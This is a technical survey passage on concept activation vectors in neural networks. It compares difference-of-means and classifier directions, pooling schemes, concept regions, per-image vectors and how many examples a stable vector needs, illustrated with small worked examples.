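Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, arrive at the same vector by a different route. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. They instead predict the activations from the label t, by finding the vectors h and c that minimise

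$$\sum_{x} \lVert f_l(x) - t\,h - c \rVert^2 .$$

This amounts to a separate regression for each unit, and the solution is

$$h = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(f_l(x),\, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}.$$

The vector h is called a *pattern-based* CAV. Suppose t is 1 for photos with the concept and 0 for the rest, and a share p of the photos have it. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻) and the variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio, h, is the difference of means. The regression form also works for labels with more than two values, such as the number of stripes.

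### An example where the two methods disagree

Classifiers and differences of means can give different directions when something unrelated to the concept affects several units at once. Suppose a layer has two units. Brightness drives both equally, and stripes add 2 to the first. Three plain photos and three striped ones, with matching brightness, give these activations:

| Brightness | Plain photo | Striped photo |
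|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (5, 3) |
| 5 | (5, 5) | (7, 5) |

The mean activation is (3, 3) for the plain photos and (5, 3) for the striped ones, so the difference of means is (2, 0). Adding stripes to a photo changes its activation by exactly this vector. However, the vector is a mediocre detector of stripes, with an AUROC of 0.78. It uses only the first unit, which is at 5 for both the brightest plain photo and the striped photo of medium brightness.

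An SVM gives the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second unit's activation from the first's cancels the brightness and leaves 2 for every striped photo and 0 for every plain one, so the AUROC is 1. But the vector is 45 degrees away from the change that stripes cause, because it gives the second unit a negative weight to cancel brightness even though that unit does not respond to stripes.

Pahde and colleagues work out how far the classifier turns in a more general case. The concept adds (1, 0) to the activation, and there are two sources of noise: one with variance σ² in each unit independently, and one with variance 1 along the direction (sin τ, cos τ). The classifier then favours the direction

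$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right),$$

because the scores vary least along it for a given distance between the two means. With τ = 45° and σ² = 0.1, this is (1, −0.83), about 40 degrees away from (1, 0). As σ² approaches zero, the direction approaches the (1, −1) of the photo example. The difference of means stays at (1, 0) on average whatever the noise.

The difference of means can pick up properties that correlate with the concept. If every striped photo were 2 brighter than its plain counterpart, the striped activations would be (5, 3), (7, 5) and (9, 7), and the difference of means would be (4, 2), a mixture of stripes and brightness. The SVM would still give (1, −1), because the second unit measures brightness exactly and the SVM can subtract it. Real networks rarely allow such an exact correction, so classifiers pick up correlated properties too. *Post-Hoc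 Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both methods compute each vector without taking account of the directions of other concepts.

Scaling a unit's responses also affects the two methods differently. Multiplying the responses by ten multiplies the unit's entry in the difference of means by ten, but it divides the unit's weight in a logistic regression without a penalty by ten, so the classifier's scores stay the same. Rescaling the units beforehand brings classifier vectors closer to the direction of the concept, but Pahde and colleagues note that researchers often skip this step.

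To see which method works better in real networks, Pahde and colleagues used pairs of images that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp on a photo of a skin lesion. The difference between the two activations shows how the concept affects the network. In every layer of VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to this direction than the SVM vector was, though the SVM better separated images with the concept from those without it. This test is somewhat biased towards the difference of means, since the average change over such pairs is itself a difference of means. But they also trained networks on synthetic birds whose class depended on a single part, such as the beak. When that part is the only useful clue, TCAV scores should be as extreme as possible. The difference of means gave such scores in all three networks tested, and the classifier vectors in only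 one.

The two methods sometimes agree more closely than this. In ResNet50, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found a surprisingly high average cosine similarity between the two methods' vectors, and images made to visualize each vector were usually indistinguishable.

Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means when the direction itself matters, and say that a classifier may be better for detecting whether a concept is present. When comparing networks, it also matters to use the same method throughout, because a difference between methods could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between networks. In the photo example, brightness moves activations along (1, 1), so the cosine between "striped" and "bright" is 0.71 if "striped" is a difference of means and 0 if it comes from the SVM.

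### Pooling: keeping positions, channels or both

Activations in a convolutional layer have a position as well as a channel. Kim and colleagues flatten the whole grid into one list, so the vector has a separate weight for every channel at every position. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) calls this a 3D vector and compares it with two smaller kinds. A 1D vector has one weight per channel and comes from activations averaged over positions. A 2D vector has one weight per position and comes from activations averaged over channels. For AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, a 1D vector has 256 weights, a 2D vector 169 and a 3D vector 43,264.

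A tiny layer with two channels and two positions, left and right, shows what each average loses:

| Photo | Stripes channel (left, right) | Green channel (left, right) | Averaged over positions (stripes, green) | Averaged over channels (left, right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra on the left | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Zebra on the right | (0, 4) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Frog on the left | (0, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

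A 3D vector can separate zebras from frogs and left from right, and it can represent combined concepts such as "striped on the left". A 1D vector can make only the first distinction, and a 2D vector only the second.

Because of this flexibility, a 3D vector may learn the position of the stripes along with the stripes themselves if most of the striped examples have them on the left. Nicolson and colleagues produced such vectors deliberately, using synthetic images with stripes on only one side. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the same problem in ordinary photos. Their vectors for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the image, possibly because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Vectors from pooled activations relied on the corners much less.

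A 1D vector is equivalent to a 3D vector with the same weight at every position. If z is the activation and every weight in channel c equals α_c, then

$$v \cdot z = \sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} v_{c,i,j}\, z_{c,i,j} = \sum_{c} \alpha_c \sum_{i,j} z_{c,i,j},$$

so only each channel's total over all positions matters. For the difference of means, it makes no difference whether researchers average the activations first or the finished vector afterwards. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, average afterwards. For a classifier the order matters, because training on pooled activations can lead to a different boundary. Motzkus, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts*, train on the full grid and then average the vector, so their 1D vectors are not quite the same thing as those of Mikriukov and colleagues.

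Averaging each channel over all positions makes a 1D vector unaffected by a concept's location but not by its size, because stripes that cover twice as many positions raise the average twice as much. Mikriukov and colleagues describe 1D vectors as unaffected by both. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect that taking each channel's maximum instead of its average would remove the effect of size, but they did not test this.

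A 1D vector can still be used to locate a concept, because its dot product with the channels at each position gives a map of where the network responds to the concept. ConEx uses such maps to explain individual predictions. An older method, Net2Vec, trains the channel weights directly so that the map matches a hand-drawn mask of the concept.

Mikriukov and colleagues found that 2D vectors were the worst at separating concepts. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of concept images a classifier finds with the share of its detections that are correct. For stripes, zigzags and dots in the last ResNet50 layer they tested, F1 was 0.96 with 1D vectors and 0.42 with 2D vectors. This suggests that the network represents such concepts mainly through its channels. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend using 1D vectors by default, partly because these vectors also vary less from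 one training run to the next.

### Vectors found without labels

All the methods so far need someone to name the concept and collect examples of it. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, instead look for patterns that recur in the activations. Their method, ICE, treats every position in every image as a separate sample, since a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. With n images and a grid of h by w positions, this gives a table V with n·h·w rows and one column per channel. ICE then approximates V as the product of two smaller tables:

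$$\min_{S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0} \lVert V - SP \rVert_F .$$

Each row of P is a direction with one weight per channel, called a *non-negative concept activation vector* (NCAV). Each row of S gives the amount of every NCAV at one position. Suppose a layer has three channels and ICE finds the NCAVs (2, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 3). A position with activation (4, 2, 3) is then twice the first plus the second. Neither P nor S can contain negative numbers, so NCAVs cannot cancel each other out. The activations must also be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

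An NCAV can never have the form (1, −1), which the SVM used to subtract brightness from stripes. It is closer to a pattern-based vector, since both are meant to reproduce the activations rather than draw a boundary. But ICE chooses its patterns to minimise the total error, not to match any particular concept, so it favours common and strong patterns, and a rare concept may not get its own NCAV. The researcher also has to choose how many NCAVs to extract, then look at the images and regions where each one is strong to decide what it represents.

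Zhang and colleagues applied ICE to one class at a time and compared it with clustering and with principal component analysis, which allows negative numbers. They replaced the activations with the approximation SP and measured how well this preserved the network's predictions. Principal components preserved them best, with NCAVs close behind and clustering worst. With 30 or more NCAVs per class, accuracy fell by only 2 to 5 percent. NCAVs did best in experiments on whether people could understand the concepts.

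ICE can also supply probe data for ordinary CAVs. Mikriukov and colleagues applied it to YOLOv5, an object detector, using photos of people. They inspected 30 NCAVs from three layers and kept three that they could recognise as "legs", "head" and "torso". They then cut out 100 image patches for each, pasted them onto random backgrounds, and used the resulting images to train CAVs in several detectors.

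### One direction for the whole dataset

A CAV is *global*, meaning that one vector represents the concept for every input. A researcher computes it once and then uses it to score any image, whereas a local explanation describes how the network processed one particular image. The vector is not necessarily valid in other layers or networks, and it may fit some images better than others. Motzkus and colleagues traced which parts of individual images were related to a global vector, and found large differences in how object detectors used the same vector from one image to another.

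Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, identifies two assumptions behind using a single vector. A flat boundary must be able to separate activations with the concept from those without it, and activations with the concept must be similar enough for one direction to capture most of what they share. Both assumptions can fail. Suppose half of the examples of "head" are close-ups with activation (4, 0), half are distant heads with activation (0, 4), and every photo without a head gives (2, 2). Photos with and without heads have the same mean, (2, 2), so the difference of means is zero. No straight line can separate photos with heads from those without, because (2, 2) lies halfway between the two kinds of head. A network could still use "head" through a nonlinear function in the next layer. Some researchers therefore compute a separate vector for each image.

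### Concept vectors in language models

Researchers build concept vectors for language models in essentially the same way. *From Stories to Features* (2026) describes the difference of means as a common approach, cites earlier work that used it for truth and refusal, and applies it to 1,036 concepts. A transformer has a sequence of tokens instead of a grid of positions, so researchers either take the residual stream at a particular token or average it over many tokens.

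Several studies from 2026 follow a method that Sofroniew and colleagues developed for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As *World Properties without World Models* (2026) explains, the model wrote short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. The vector for an emotion is the mean activation over its stories minus the mean over the other emotions' stories. The prompt forbade the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so that the vector would represent the emotion rather than the word. Models do not always follow this rule. *World Properties without World Models* generated 1,300 texts with the same prompt and discarded 493, almost all because they named an emotion.

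*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) builds vectors for 23 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 125 stories for each. It records layer 21 of 32 and averages over all tokens from the 50th onward. If μ_e is the mean over the stories for emotion e, the vector is μ_e minus the mean over all 23 emotions. This appears to differ from subtracting the mean of the *other* emotions, but with K emotions and equally many stories for each,

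$$\mu_e - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j}\mu_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(\mu_e - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne e}\mu_j\right).$$

The two vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length. Both are relative vectors like those of Kim and colleagues, because they contrast one emotion with other emotions rather than with text in general.

The original method includes one more step, which removes directions that are also prominent in neutral text. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses a version of it in two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. It takes the mean activation u_e over nine stories for an emotion, finds the main directions p_1, …, p_K in which 40 neutral stories vary, and subtracts the part of u_e that lies along them:

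$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k .$$

This step addresses the problem shown in the brightness example. Stories about an emotion also share general properties of language, which the vector would otherwise include. But the step can also remove part of the concept if the emotion lies partly along a neutral direction.

The method also works with different kinds of input. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) builds emotion vectors by averaging activations over text tokens for stories and over image tokens for pictures. Like 1D pooling in a convolutional network, averaging over image tokens keeps the dimensions of the activation and discards the position.

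## When one direction does not describe a concept

A flat boundary cannot always separate a concept from everything else, as the example of close-up and distant heads showed, and there is no particular reason to expect that it can. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier for tigers, zebras, lions and cows. The classifier's final step is linear, so linear functions must be able to separate the four animals in its last hidden layer. Stripes need not be separable in this way, because they were not among the labels.

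Suppose this layer has two units, and every tiger gives the activation (1, 1), every zebra (−1, −1), every lion (1, −1) and every cow (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the other three, but none can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows, and the difference of means is again zero. The layer still represents stripes, because the product of the two units' activations is 1 for every striped animal and −1 for every plain one.

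### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a *concept activation region*, the part of the feature space where examples of the concept predominate. They assume only that neighbouring activations in a densely populated area agree on whether the concept is present. A *kernel* κ(a, b) measures how close two activations are. The Gaussian kernel, which they usually found best, is exp(−γ²‖a − b‖²), where γ sets how quickly closeness falls off with distance. The *concept density* at a point a is its average closeness to the concept examples P minus its average closeness to the other examples N:

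$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \kappa(a, f_l(x)) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \kappa(a, f_l(x)).$$

With γ = 1 and one photo of each animal, the density of "striped" is 0.48 at the tiger and the zebra, and −0.48 at the lion and the cow. Crabbé and van der Schaar train an SVM with the same kernel to define the region, because checking a point then requires comparing it only with the examples that determine the boundary. If the region were every point with positive density, checking a point would require comparing it with every example.

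The density's gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest, also provides a concept vector at each point. This vector points towards higher values of the second unit at (1, 0), halfway between the lion and the tiger, but towards lower values at (−1, 0), halfway between the cow and the zebra, so no single vector could describe the concept at both points. If the kernel is the plain dot product a·b, the density becomes a·(μ⁺ − μ⁻), and its gradient is the difference of means at every point.

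To test the regions, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained networks on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photos of birds. The concepts included "loop" for digits and 112 visual attributes for birds. For each concept, they trained a kernel classifier and a linear one on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without, then tested both on new examples. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in later layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the later layers being narrower, since a flat boundary separates points less easily in fewer dimensions. The digit network's last hidden layer, for example, has only five units for ten digits.

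The advantage was much smaller when Crabbé and van der Schaar repeated the bird experiment with ResNet50. The kernel classifiers reached 89 percent accuracy and the linear ones 87 percent. Higher accuracy is also only indirect evidence of scattered clusters, because a kernel classifier can outperform a linear one on a single cluster with a curved edge.

They also replaced the TCAV score with the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. Across classes and concepts, the correlation between this share and the true share of examples showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. However, TCAV scores are not meant to match how often a concept occurs.

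### Why distances matter when comparing networks

An *isometry* is a map that preserves the distance between any two points, such as a rotation, reflection or translation. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that isometries do not affect explanations based on a *radial* kernel, one that depends only on distance. The proof applies an isometry τ to every activation and undoes it at the start of the next layer, so the network's output stays the same. Writing the kernel as a function χ of distance,

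$$\kappa(\tau(a), \tau(b)) = \chi(\lVert \tau(a) - \tau(b) \rVert) = \chi(\lVert a - b \rVert) = \kappa(a, b).$$

The density is computed entirely from these kernel values, so it does not change. SVM training also uses the activations only through the kernel values between pairs of examples, so it finds the same solution, and the trained SVM classifies every input as before.

This property matters because separate training runs of a model can differ by what looks like a random rotation, as McCann found for Pythia, and a comparison of concepts should ignore that rotation. If a photo falls inside the "striped" region of one network but outside that of the other, rotation alone cannot be the cause. A researcher can therefore compare the networks by computing the intersection over union of the photos inside the two regions. Crabbé and van der Schaar use this measure to compare two concepts in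 one network, but it also works for one concept in two networks.

Ordinary concept vectors have a similar advantage if researchers compare their scores instead of their coordinates. Rotating a feature space rotates both the activations and the difference of means, so their dot products don't change. The same is true for a linear SVM. The main advantage of regions over vectors is that they can handle concepts that no flat boundary can separate. Regions still need a kernel width suited to each network, because uniform rescaling changes distances. They can also change when networks differ by more than an isometry.

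### One vector per image

A region can cover several clusters without showing how many there are. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) look for the clusters by computing a separate vector for each image. Each image needs a *segmentation mask* that marks the concept's pixels.

Each vector has one weight per channel and, like a 1D vector, gives a map of the image, which the method rescales to 100 by 100 pixels and squashes to values between 0 and 1. Let m_ij be the value of this map at pixel (i, j), and let c_ij be 1 if the pixel belongs to the concept and 0 otherwise. With n pixels in total, the optimisation looks for the weights that maximise

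$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i,j}\Big[\alpha\, m_{ij}\, c_{ij} + (1-\alpha)(1-m_{ij})(1-c_{ij})\Big],$$

where α is the share of the image outside the concept. (The paper presents this expression as a loss to minimise, but that would produce the reverse of the mask.) If a car covers 10 percent of the image, α is 0.9, and each car pixel counts nine times as much as a background pixel. Net2Vec works in a similar way but optimises one vector for all images together.

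Mikriukov and colleagues then group the vectors in two ways. They use an algorithm called UMAP to reduce each vector to a point z in the plane, and fit a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the points as a blend of K bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(z) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

Cloud k has centre μ_k, shape Σ_k and share π_k of the points. A statistical criterion that penalises extra clouds determines their number, K. The result is easy to plot, but UMAP distorts the distances between vectors, so Mikriukov and colleagues also applied hierarchical clustering to the original vectors, merging similar groups step by step. This gave similar results.

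Each vector represents what distinguishes an object from its background, so a cat on a sofa may get a different vector from a cat beside a dog. This makes the clusters harder to interpret. The vectors for "person", for example, included groups for tennis, baseball, skiing and surfing, which could reflect courts, snow and water as much as differences in how the network represents people.

### Near cars, distant cars and trucks

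Mikriukov and colleagues tested the method on six networks and three datasets. From MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, they took 3,212 masks for 19 concepts covering people, vehicles and animals. From PASCAL VOC, they took 2,147 masks for 20 concepts. The third dataset had 165 images of capybaras, which were absent from the networks' training data. Four of the networks were image classifiers (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN) and two were object detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR). ViT, SWIN and DETR use transformers.

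In both detectors, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four classifiers had only the near and middle-distance groups. This may be because the classifiers learned from photos in which the main object is usually large, and because their later layers have coarse grids that lose small objects. Mikriukov and colleagues chose by hand where to stop merging groups, so the number of sub-concepts partly depends on that choice.

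Different concepts can also overlap. In all six networks, the vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" were poorly separated. Mikriukov and colleagues measured separation by dividing the smallest distance from a concept's vectors to those of any other concept by the average distance within the concept. This ratio was 0.04 to 0.12 for trucks and 0.36 to 0.78 for zebras. Because the measure uses the smallest distance, a single mislabelled image can make two concepts look inseparable, and some vehicles carried both the "car" and "truck" labels. The "truck" label also covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, some of which look much like cars or buses.

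More than 20 percent of the vectors' nearest neighbours belonged to a different concept. When Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the MS COCO vectors for all concepts together, the share that matched the most common concept in their cluster ranged from 22 to 61 percent across the networks and layers, with the highest share in SWIN's last layer. DETR reached 48 percent in an intermediate layer but only 22 percent in the last layer they tested, so the choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of network.

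### Segmentation with one vector or several

If sub-concepts matter, several vectors should locate a concept better than one. Mikriukov and colleagues averaged the vectors in each group to get sub-concept vectors, and all of a concept's vectors to get an overall mean. They compared both with Net2Vec's single trained vector by measuring how well each one's maps matched the masks. The table shows the average IoU on MS COCO for the last layer tested in each network.

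| Network | Net2Vec, one trained vector | Best-matching sub-concept vector | Mean of all image vectors | Each image's own vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The single vector trained with Net2Vec scored higher than the sub-concept vectors in the last layers of DETR, ViT and SWIN, even though taking the best match out of several favours the sub-concept vectors. In the shallowest layer tested, the sub-concept vectors scored 0.03 to 0.08 higher in every network except SWIN. The mean of all image vectors scored worse than the Net2Vec vector in every network, so averaging image vectors is not a good substitute for training a single one. The last column is not a fair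 comparison, because each vector was tested on the image that produced it.

### How averaging hides a sub-concept

Mikriukov and colleagues state that training sets of only 50 to 100 images already average out smaller sub-concepts. They support this with a calculation rather than an experiment. Suppose 10 of 100 images show a sub-concept, and a researcher trains vectors on random samples of 10 images, hoping that one sample will isolate it. The chance that a sample contains at least seven images of the sub-concept is about 8 in 10 million. Random sampling is therefore very unlikely to isolate a rare sub-concept, but the calculation does not show how much information about the sub-concept is lost when a vector is trained on all 100 images.

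A concept vector computed as a difference of means can mostly reflect the most common kind of example. If 90 photos of near cars each add (4, 0) to the activation and 10 photos of distant cars each add (0, 4), the vector is (3.6, 0.4), and its cosine with the direction for distant cars is 0.11. Collecting ten times as many photos in the same proportions would not change this.

Now compare two networks that respond to cars differently. To keep the example simple, suppose their axes happen to match, and half of the cars are near and half distant:

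| Photo | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Near car | (2, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Distant car | (2, 2) | (0, 4) |
| No car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

In both networks, the difference of means is (2, 2), every car scores 8 and every other photo scores 0. The cosine between the vectors, the correlation between the scores and both AUROCs are therefore 1. But the next layer of network B can respond to near cars alone by using the first unit, while the next layer of network A cannot distinguish near cars from distant ones.

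Concept activation regions would not reveal this difference either, since each network's region could contain all the cars and nothing else. CKA is 0.45 over one near car, one distant car and two photos without cars, which indicates that the networks differ but not that the difference concerns the distance of cars. Vectors for individual images would show this, because they would form one group in network A and two in network B.

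The agreement between the single vectors also depends on the mix of photos. If 90 percent of the cars were near, network A's vector would still be (2, 2), but network B's would be (3.6, 0.4), and the cosine between them would fall to 0.78.

### Subspaces and distributions in language models

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) represents a concept in a language model by a *subspace*, the set of all weighted sums of several basis vectors, rather than by a single vector. It treats a concept as a set of possible labels, such as different professions, and one direction may not be enough to tell many labels apart.

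*Beyond Single Concept Vector* (2024) computes a vector for the same concept from each of several probing datasets and fits a Gaussian distribution to those vectors. Researchers can then sample new vectors at a chosen distance from the mean. The distribution captures how much the vector varies between datasets, but it has only one peak, so it would describe two separate sub-concepts poorly, placing the peak between them.

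### The case for a single vector

A single vector is still a sensible starting point. It needs only labels for whole images, whereas the local method needs a mask for each image. Optimising the local vectors takes about as much computation as training a Net2Vec vector, but hierarchical clustering adds computation that grows with the square of the number of images. A single vector is also easier to use, because the same direction applies to every input.

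The results for ResNet50 and the three transformer-based networks also suggest that using one vector often loses little accuracy. But accuracy does not measure whether two networks divide a concept in the same way, as the example of networks A and B shows. A researcher who suspects a particular division, such as between near and distant cars, can test for it without masks by comparing separate vectors for the two groups. These vectors would be parallel in network A and perpendicular in network B.

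## How many examples a stable vector needs

Separate vectors for near and distant cars will differ somewhat even in a network that treats all cars alike, because each vector comes from a limited number of photos. The same is true of vectors for one concept in two networks. To interpret such a difference, a researcher needs to know how much a vector changes when only the sample of photos or the training run changes.

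### Fifteen runs in six networks

Mikriukov and colleagues measured this in the study that compared 1D, 2D and 3D vectors. They tested three object detectors (YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN and SSD) on "head", "legs" and "torso", and three image classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet) on stripes, zigzags and dots. In each run they trained a classifier on 80 images of the concept and tested it on 20 others. They repeated this N = 15 times with different starting conditions and defined the stability of a concept in a layer as

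$$S = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \text{F1}_i\right) \times \left(\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)\right).$$

The first factor is the average F1 score, and the second is the average cosine over all 105 pairs of runs. The table shows some of the results.

| Network and layer | Vector | Mean F1 | Mean cosine | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, first layer tested | 1D | 0.749 | 0.977 | 0.732 |
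| YOLOv5, first layer tested | 3D | 0.576 | 0.346 | 0.199 |
| ResNet50, first layer tested | 1D | 0.668 | 0.969 | 0.647 |
| EfficientNet, last layer tested | 3D | 0.979 | 0.638 | 0.625 |
| ResNet50, last layer tested | 2D | 0.423 | 0.976 | 0.413 |

The 1D vectors were the most stable overall, with stability between 0.88 and 0.92 in each network's best layer. The 3D vectors often separated concepts just as well but varied much more between runs. The 2D vectors in ResNet50 barely changed between runs but detected concepts poorly.

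Stability is the product of consistency and accuracy, so the score alone does not show which factor is low. The third and fourth rows have almost the same stability, but the ResNet50 vectors are consistent and only moderately accurate, while the EfficientNet vectors are accurate but inconsistent. Reporting the two factors separately is better for comparing networks.

Mikriukov and colleagues also trained vectors on 20, 40 and 60 images. Stability generally rose with the number of images, but vectors trained on 80 were usually only marginally more stable than those trained on 40 or 60. They recommend at least 40 to 60 images per concept, and in their conclusion they give 60 as the minimum for high stability in most cases.

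This advice may be optimistic for anyone who collects new images. Any two sets of 80 images from the same 100 share at least 60, so vectors from separate images would probably agree less. This overlap makes the low cosines of the 3D vectors more surprising. They may be low because these vectors have far more weights than there are training images. Gradient descent changes a classifier's weights only along directions that the training activations span. If the weights start at random values and no penalty shrinks them, the part outside those directions stays random. A difference of means has no starting weights, so it avoids this problem.

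### Concept vectors as random vectors

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, treat a concept vector as a random vector, since a different sample of photos would have produced a different one. Suppose a researcher independently draws n₊ photos with the concept and n₋ without it, and let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be the covariance matrices of the two groups' activations. The difference of means then has covariance

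$$\operatorname{Cov}(v_{\text{diff}}) = \frac{\Sigma_+}{n_+} + \frac{\Sigma_-}{n_-}.$$

Averaging n independent activations divides their covariance by n, and the two terms add because the two samples are independent. The *total variance* V is the sum of the variances of the vector's entries, which is the trace of its covariance matrix. Doubling the size of both samples halves V but reduces the typical size of the error, which is the square root of V, by only 29 percent.

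The formula also suggests why 1D vectors are more stable. Stability depends on how large V is compared with the squared length of the true difference between the means. A 3D vector includes the noise from every position. Averaging over positions cancels some of this noise but preserves much of the effect of a concept that can appear anywhere in the image.

Photos without the concept are usually much easier to find than photos with it, so Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, hold the concept photos fixed and increase only the number N of random photos. They prove that V then falls in proportion to 1/N. This is exact for the difference of means, where V = tr(Σ₋)/N. For SVMs and penalized logistic regression, it holds for large N under certain technical conditions.

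However, adding random photos alone can make a vector more stable only up to a point. The proof treats the concept photos as fixed, so it leaves out the variation that would come from choosing other photos of stripes. Schnoor and colleagues treat both groups as random, and in their formula the term Σ₊/n₊ remains however large n₋ becomes. If the activations of each group have total variance T, then V is 0.04T with 50 photos in each group. Increasing the photos without the concept to 500 lowers V to 0.022T, and an unlimited supply would lower it only to 0.02T. Using 100 photos in each group would also give 0.02T.

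Wenkmann and Garreau tested their theory on models for images, text, tables, and images combined with text. For each of several values of N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors from different random samples, and repeated this ten times. They fitted the variance with curves of the form a/N + b, where b is the part that remains however large N becomes. The theory predicts that b is zero. In one ResNet50 layer, the fitted b made up about 30 percent of the variance at N = 300 for the difference of means, 80 percent for logistic regression and 98 percent for the SVM, so more random photos would hardly have reduced the SVM's variance. The difference of means followed the 1/N rule most closely, and in their tests on tabular data it also gave the lowest variance for a given amount of computation.

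In separate experiments, Wenkmann and Garreau found that using more concept examples generally made the vectors more stable too. The variance also depended on the layer, how they rescaled the activations and the strength of the penalty, so enough examples for one network may be too few for another. Changing the classifier's starting weights had little effect, but they tested this only on a small network for tabular data, where leftover random weights are less likely to be a problem.

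A more stable vector does not always give a more stable TCAV score, because a tiny change in the vector can change the sign of a sensitivity close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often levelled off as N grew, so they recommend averaging the scores of several vectors. Schnoor and colleagues instead use all the examples to compute one vector, and replace the count of positive sensitivities with an average of Φ(S/τ). S is the sensitivity for one input, τ is its standard error, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. A sensitivity half a standard error above zero counts as 0.69 instead of 1. With the plain count, a few sensitivities near zero can make the TCAV scores of two networks differ by chance.

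### Measuring the noise with split halves

The theory describes how quickly the noise shrinks but not how large it is in a particular network. To measure the noise, a researcher can randomly split the probe data into two halves and compute a vector from each. The cosine between the two vectors is the *split-half agreement*, r.

Write each estimate as d + e, where d is the true difference between the means and e is an error with total variance V. If the errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to d. The dot product of the two estimates is then about ‖d‖², and the squared length of each is about ‖d‖² + V, so

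$$r \approx \frac{\lVert d \rVert^2}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + V}.$$

Using m times as many examples in both groups divides V by m, which changes the agreement to

$$r_m \approx \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}.$$

A small pilot can therefore show how many examples a stable vector needs. If vectors from two halves of the pilot, each with 25 photos of the concept and 25 others, agree at r = 0.5, an agreement of 0.9 requires nine times as many photos, or 225 of each kind. The formula fits the results of *From Stories to Features*. Vectors from 8 stories per pole had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 but agreed only at a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per pole, the cosine rose to 0.91 to 0.93, as the formula predicts.

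If the split-half agreement is r, the cosine between an estimate and the true direction is about √r, which is higher than r because only one of the two vectors is noisy. For example, a split-half agreement of 0.81 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.9.

The number of examples needed also depends on how closely the examples agree. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. These vectors worked more reliably when the activation differences between positive and negative training examples had a higher cosine similarity with the resulting vector. For a given number of examples, a higher cosine similarity also means V is smaller relative to ‖d‖², so the vector is more stable.

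### Accuracy settles before direction

A classifier can be accurate long before its vector is stable. Suppose a layer has 600 units, and within each group of photos every unit varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The concept shifts the mean activation by a distance of 4. With n photos in each group, V is 2·600/n. An estimated vector has a cosine of about √r with the true direction, so the average scores of the two groups are 4√r apart, and

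$$\text{AUROC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{4\sqrt{r}}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

| Photos in each group | Cosine between two independent estimates | AUROC on new photos |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 0.87 | 0.996 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.998 |

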